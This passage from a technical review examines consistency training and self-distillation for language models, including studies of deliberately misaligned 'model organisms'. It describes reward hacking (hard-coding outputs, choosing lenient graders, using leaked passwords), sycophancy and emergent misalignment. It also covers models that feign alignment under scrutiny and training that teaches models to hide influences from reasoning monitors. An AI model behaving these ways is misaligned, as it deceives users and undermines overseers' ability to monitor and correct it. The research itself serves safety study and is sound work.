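In the chemistry run that collapsed, accuracy peaked just two steps before it fell to zero, so it gave almost no warning. The size of the divergence between teacher and student is also a poor indicator. In the 100-step runs, it averaged 0.005 both for the teacher that copied the student every 50 steps and for the moving-average teacher at 0.1, but their final entropies were 0.42 and 2.25, respectively.

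The *length tail*, the ratio of the longest response to the average one, gave an earlier warning in one case. With a copy every 2 steps, the ratio began to grow about 12 steps before the average length jumped at step 87, and passed 4 just before the jump. But one to three long responses out of 64 can also push the ratio over 3.2 while training is healthy. The researchers therefore use the threshold only to postpone a copy, where a false alarm does little harm. The measure would not be informative for alignment pairs whose answers are a single letter.

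Entropy can rise or fall before a failure. It rose under the fast teachers in the chemistry runs, and it fell towards zero when the student began to repeat itself. Low entropy alone does not indicate a failure, as the student with the fixed teacher ended the 100-step run at 0.17 with 69.7% accuracy. Comparing the student's entropy with the teacher's on the same text, as Liu and colleagues do, makes the value easier to interpret.

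Even so, entropy does not measure the variety of a model's solutions. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised accuracy on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance of at least one success in 16 tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained by reinforcement learning, but its solutions varied less.

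The pattern of the divergence over time is more informative than its size. According to *When Should the Teacher Move?*, copying an improved student into the teacher produces a brief spike in the divergence, which shrinks as the student adapts to its new teacher. A copy that only passes on the student's drift produces no spike, and entropy grows gradually. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs, full copies every ten steps made the divergence rise and fall in time with the copies, within a stable range. With a frozen teacher, the divergence slowly declined as the student had less left to learn from it. With moving averages at 0.02 and 0.05, both the divergence and the entropy rose late in the run. An engineer who sees the divergence swing can therefore start by checking whether the swings line up with the copying schedule.

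## Which behaviour becomes fixed

Training can converge smoothly to a wrong answer. The loss curve does not show this, because the loss depends only on whether two answers agree.

Suppose the one-weight model with a fixed target starts at $\theta_0 = -1$ instead of 1, so it favours the wrong answer even on the clean prompt. Training then moves the perturbed log-odds from $-1$ to $-2$, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.27 to 0.12. The loss at every step is the same as in the run from $\theta_0 = 1$, where this probability rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

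If the model fits a fixed target perfectly, its accuracy on perturbed prompts equals the starting model's accuracy on clean ones. Suppose the starting model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when the prompt is clean, 50 when a user suggests a wrong answer, and 85 when the user suggests the correct one. After a perfect fit, the model answers 70 correctly with either suggestion, so it gains 20 correct answers when the user is wrong and loses 15 when the user is right.

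### Seven methods and 108 misaligned models

Africa and Mani tested what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They built 108 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. They trained each of four kinds of misbehaviour into five open-weight models (7 to 20 billion parameters), using five random seeds per combination, and into two 70-billion-parameter models, using one seed per combination.

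| Misbehaviour | Training data | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | Examples of cheating, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of a program | 24 tasks that invite cheating, for example by choosing a lenient grader or using a leaked password | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment (narrow harmful training that spreads to other topics) | 3,000 financial questions with subtly risky advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
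| Spurious correlation | 2,019 restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a good rating | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, where the user's answer is correct and the model confirms it | Similar problems where the user's answer is wrong | 78% |

For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30. GPT-4o also decided whether the model had agreed with a wrong user or corrected them.

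Two of the seven methods were ACT and BCT. The other five don't use pairs of clean and perturbed prompts. They generate labels for new prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the misaligned model on those labels:

- *Self-confidence* samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* generates three responses by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
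- *Multi-view consistency* asks for a direct answer, an answer with step-by-step reasoning and an answer in a structured format. It keeps the direct answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- *Self-refinement* asks the model to improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* asks the model to score its own response from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the response.

Africa and Mani did more than 600 training runs and report how often each misbehaviour fell. The last three columns give average changes in percentage points for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

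| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Five label methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding, for example, cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

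The large drops after ACT and BCT may have occurred because the models could no longer do the tasks, and so couldn't game them, rather than because their behaviour improved. Average MMLU accuracy was 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety, and report an average of about 52% for the five label methods. But another of their tables, which groups what seem to be the same label-method runs by base model, gives averages between 25% and 42%, so it is unclear how much ability ACT and BCT destroyed.

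### Choosing the best of several samples

Methods such as self-confidence sample $k$ responses to a prompt and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this choice makes the labels worse. Let $m(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is misaligned (they write $\eta$, which here stands for the learning rate). The probability that the chosen response is misaligned is then

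$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(s_{\max})\big],$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest of the $k$ scores. Drawing more samples tends to raise $s_{\max}$. If $m$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and this probability never falls as $k$ grows. If $m$ never rises with the score, the opposite holds. The proof assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution.

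For example, suppose half of all responses get a high score and half get a low one. With three samples, the chance that all three score low is 1/8, so the chosen response has a high score 7/8 of the time. The table gives the probability that the chosen response is misaligned.

| $m$ for low and high scores | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
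| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Selection cannot move the rate outside the range of $m$, however large $k$ is. Africa and Mani estimated $m$ by sorting responses into ten groups by score. In most cases the misalignment rate varied by less than 10 points between the groups, so selection should have little effect there.

They also varied $k$, the number of candidates, when measuring reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. With $k=1$ there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking fell by 22% with self-rewarding, 17% with self-confidence and 15% with diverse decoding. With $k=16$ it fell by only 7 to 10%.

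### Training on one's own labels

Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change comes from fine-tuning on labels whose overall distribution differs from the model's usual output. The source of the labels also mattered. When they replaced half the labels with answers from the original 8B model, before it was deliberately misaligned, the reduction in reward hacking doubled from 19.5% to 39.0%. When they used answers from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the reduction fell from 24.9% to 2.4%.

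As a control, they trained each model on its own most likely response to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, close to the 9.1-point reduction from the five label methods. But it left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), whereas the label methods raised it by 4.2 points.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran a similar control on ordinary models. They trained on the answers and instruction data that BCT uses, but left the user's suggestion out of the prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the kind of suggestion BCT trains on. On Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model follow suggestions more. So fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its behaviour, but not always in the same direction.

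The rise in sycophancy is harder to explain. Africa and Mani attribute it partly to selection and refinement, but $m$ was roughly flat for sycophancy too, and the two methods with the largest increases, self-refinement (+7.8 points) and self-rewarding (+6.0), don't choose among several samples. Of the label methods, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did on the same models and seeds ($p = 0.042$, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Selection by a separate reward model lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

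Their broader explanation is that consistency training weakens misbehaviour that takes many forms and strengthens misbehaviour that always takes the same form. Suppose a model cheats 60% of the time, using each of six tricks 10% of the time, and gives the same honest answer the other 40%. Its most likely single response is the honest one, so training on that response removes the cheating. If the model instead agrees with the user in one fixed form 60% of the time, the same procedure makes it always agree.

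One test of this idea compared the labels that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' labels, averaged over both directions, was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

This is suggestive, but it measures variation between two models, not how stable one model's behaviour is when the prompt changes. The tasks also differ, and responses to a request to check a divisor will resemble each other more than responses to 24 assorted tasks, whether or not the model misbehaves. In the example with fixed agreement, training on the most likely response should have raised sycophancy, but the control did not raise it.

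Model size also affects the result. In the 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more uniformly. If so, a developer can't tell from the kind of misbehaviour alone whether consistency training will reduce it.

### Why Google DeepMind got the opposite result

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used ACT and BCT to *reduce* sycophancy. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter.

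| | Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Ordinary Gemma and Gemini models, which resisted wrong suggestions 49 to 86% of the time | Models trained to confirm users' answers, which agreed with wrong ones 78% of the time |
| Clean prompts | Kept only if the model's behaviour on them was originally safe | No such filter described |
| Targets for ACT and BCT | Fixed, from the starting weights | Live, from a new pass over the clean prompt at every step |

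Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. They argue that ordinary models usually behave well on clean prompts, whereas their own models are often sycophantic even on those. Other results fit this view. Han and colleagues also started from ordinary models and reduced sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the label methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned version. However, that comparison did not include ACT or BCT.

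The explanation is incomplete for ACT and BCT. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no user's answer for the model to agree with. If the model solves the problem correctly, the target is a correct solution, and training the model to match it should make it less sycophantic.

Filtering doesn't explain the difference well either. Irpan and colleagues say they filtered their data, but they give an explicit rule only for jailbreaks. For sycophancy, they contrast their method with earlier work that did not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong. This implies that their own training included such questions.

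The remaining factors are the source of the targets and the damage to general ability. A live target can change during training, so a good clean answer at the start does not guarantee a good target later. Africa and Mani's loss also aligns the two prompts from the end. In their example the prompts end in different sentences, so some of what the loss matches may have little to do with the user's opinion. Neither study varies these factors one at a time. A simple next experiment would be to train the same misaligned models with fixed targets.

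### The case for consistency as a general aim

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for consistency far more widely. Ordinary training grades each response separately. A sycophantic response can look reasonable on its own, and the sycophancy becomes visible only in comparison with the response to a user who holds the opposite view.

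Their proposal covers any relation that should hold between a model's answers. The simplest is agreement between answers to clean and perturbed prompts. Similarly, a model that accepts a new fact should reject statements that contradict it. When a model claims 70% confidence, it should be right about 70% of the time, although checking this requires knowing the correct answers. They argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing a correct one, so language models could do much of the judging.

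They cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can increase sycophancy. They also accept that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Their answer is that consistency should not be the only objective. A developer could minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{consistency}}(\theta),$$

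where the first term comes from supervised examples or human feedback. Alternatively, consistency training could be a later stage with a penalty for moving far from the earlier model.

A penalty on distance from the earlier model limits drift but preserves that model's mistakes. Supervised examples and human feedback can both correct those mistakes, but Pres and colleagues describe human feedback as a cause of sycophancy, since people tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

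They also consider a model that is consistent but unsafe, for example one that has learned to appear aligned whenever it expects scrutiny. They argue that this doesn't defeat their proposal, because a model that describes its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit, and deception would be harder to sustain across many related prompts. This is plausible for consistency between a model's behaviour and its reports about itself, but it doesn't apply to the narrower loss on clean and perturbed prompts, which doesn't involve any self-report.

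### What checking the clean answers can catch

Han et al. and Irpan et al. both state that their methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. A developer who knows the correct answers can check this. In the example with 100 questions, they can drop the 30 questions the model gets wrong, so that every remaining target is correct. This requires labels, or at least a reliable judge, and it may remove the hard questions on which the model is most easily swayed.

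With a live or delayed target, the check covers only the first targets, and the developer would have to repeat it during training.

Even a model trained on a correct target doesn't learn when to trust the user. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, the attention variant and a fourth method described below, then looked at questions that the models got wrong without help. Before training, a suggested answer persuaded the models on more than half of these questions, whether it was right or wrong. Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong suggestions about equally. Averaged over the questions, the drop was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger for correct suggestions than for wrong ones, depending on the method and model.

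Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of BCT that checks targets against the true labels. It keeps a target that is right, corrects a wrong target if the user's suggestion is right, and drops the remaining pairs. On Gemma, correct suggestions still lost 1.06 times as much influence as wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary BCT. They would have called the result selective if this ratio had been 0.5 or below. On Llama, the checked version did not clearly reduce the influence of wrong suggestions. About 80% of the suggestions in the training questions were wrong, so ignoring the user's suggestions remained a good strategy.

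A check on clean answers also can't show how far the correction will generalise. In the main training runs, every suggestion came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention variant reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, warn that BCT and ACT can also teach a model to stop mentioning a user's suggestion while still being influenced by it. A clean prompt contains no suggestion, so the response to it never mentions one. A model that copies this response learns to leave the influence out of its reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model. Their own method, the fourth in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, matches only how often a behaviour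 occurs. It samples many responses to each prompt and rewards those that bring the rate closer to the rate on the clean prompt. The model therefore remains free to mention the suggestion.

A check also misses misbehaviour that the clean prompts don't trigger. If the perturbed prompts trigger it, training towards the good clean answers can still correct it. Gautam and colleagues report that consistency training reduced misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. But if neither prompt in any pair contains the trigger, the check finds nothing and the loss has nothing to correct. Africa and Mani did not test models that hide their aims, but they expect such behaviour to be coherent, and they found that consistency training tends to strengthen coherent behaviour.

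They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and testing for misbehaviour both before and after it. The second test is needed because consistency training can increase misbehaviour. In their runs, the misaligned models' average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs.
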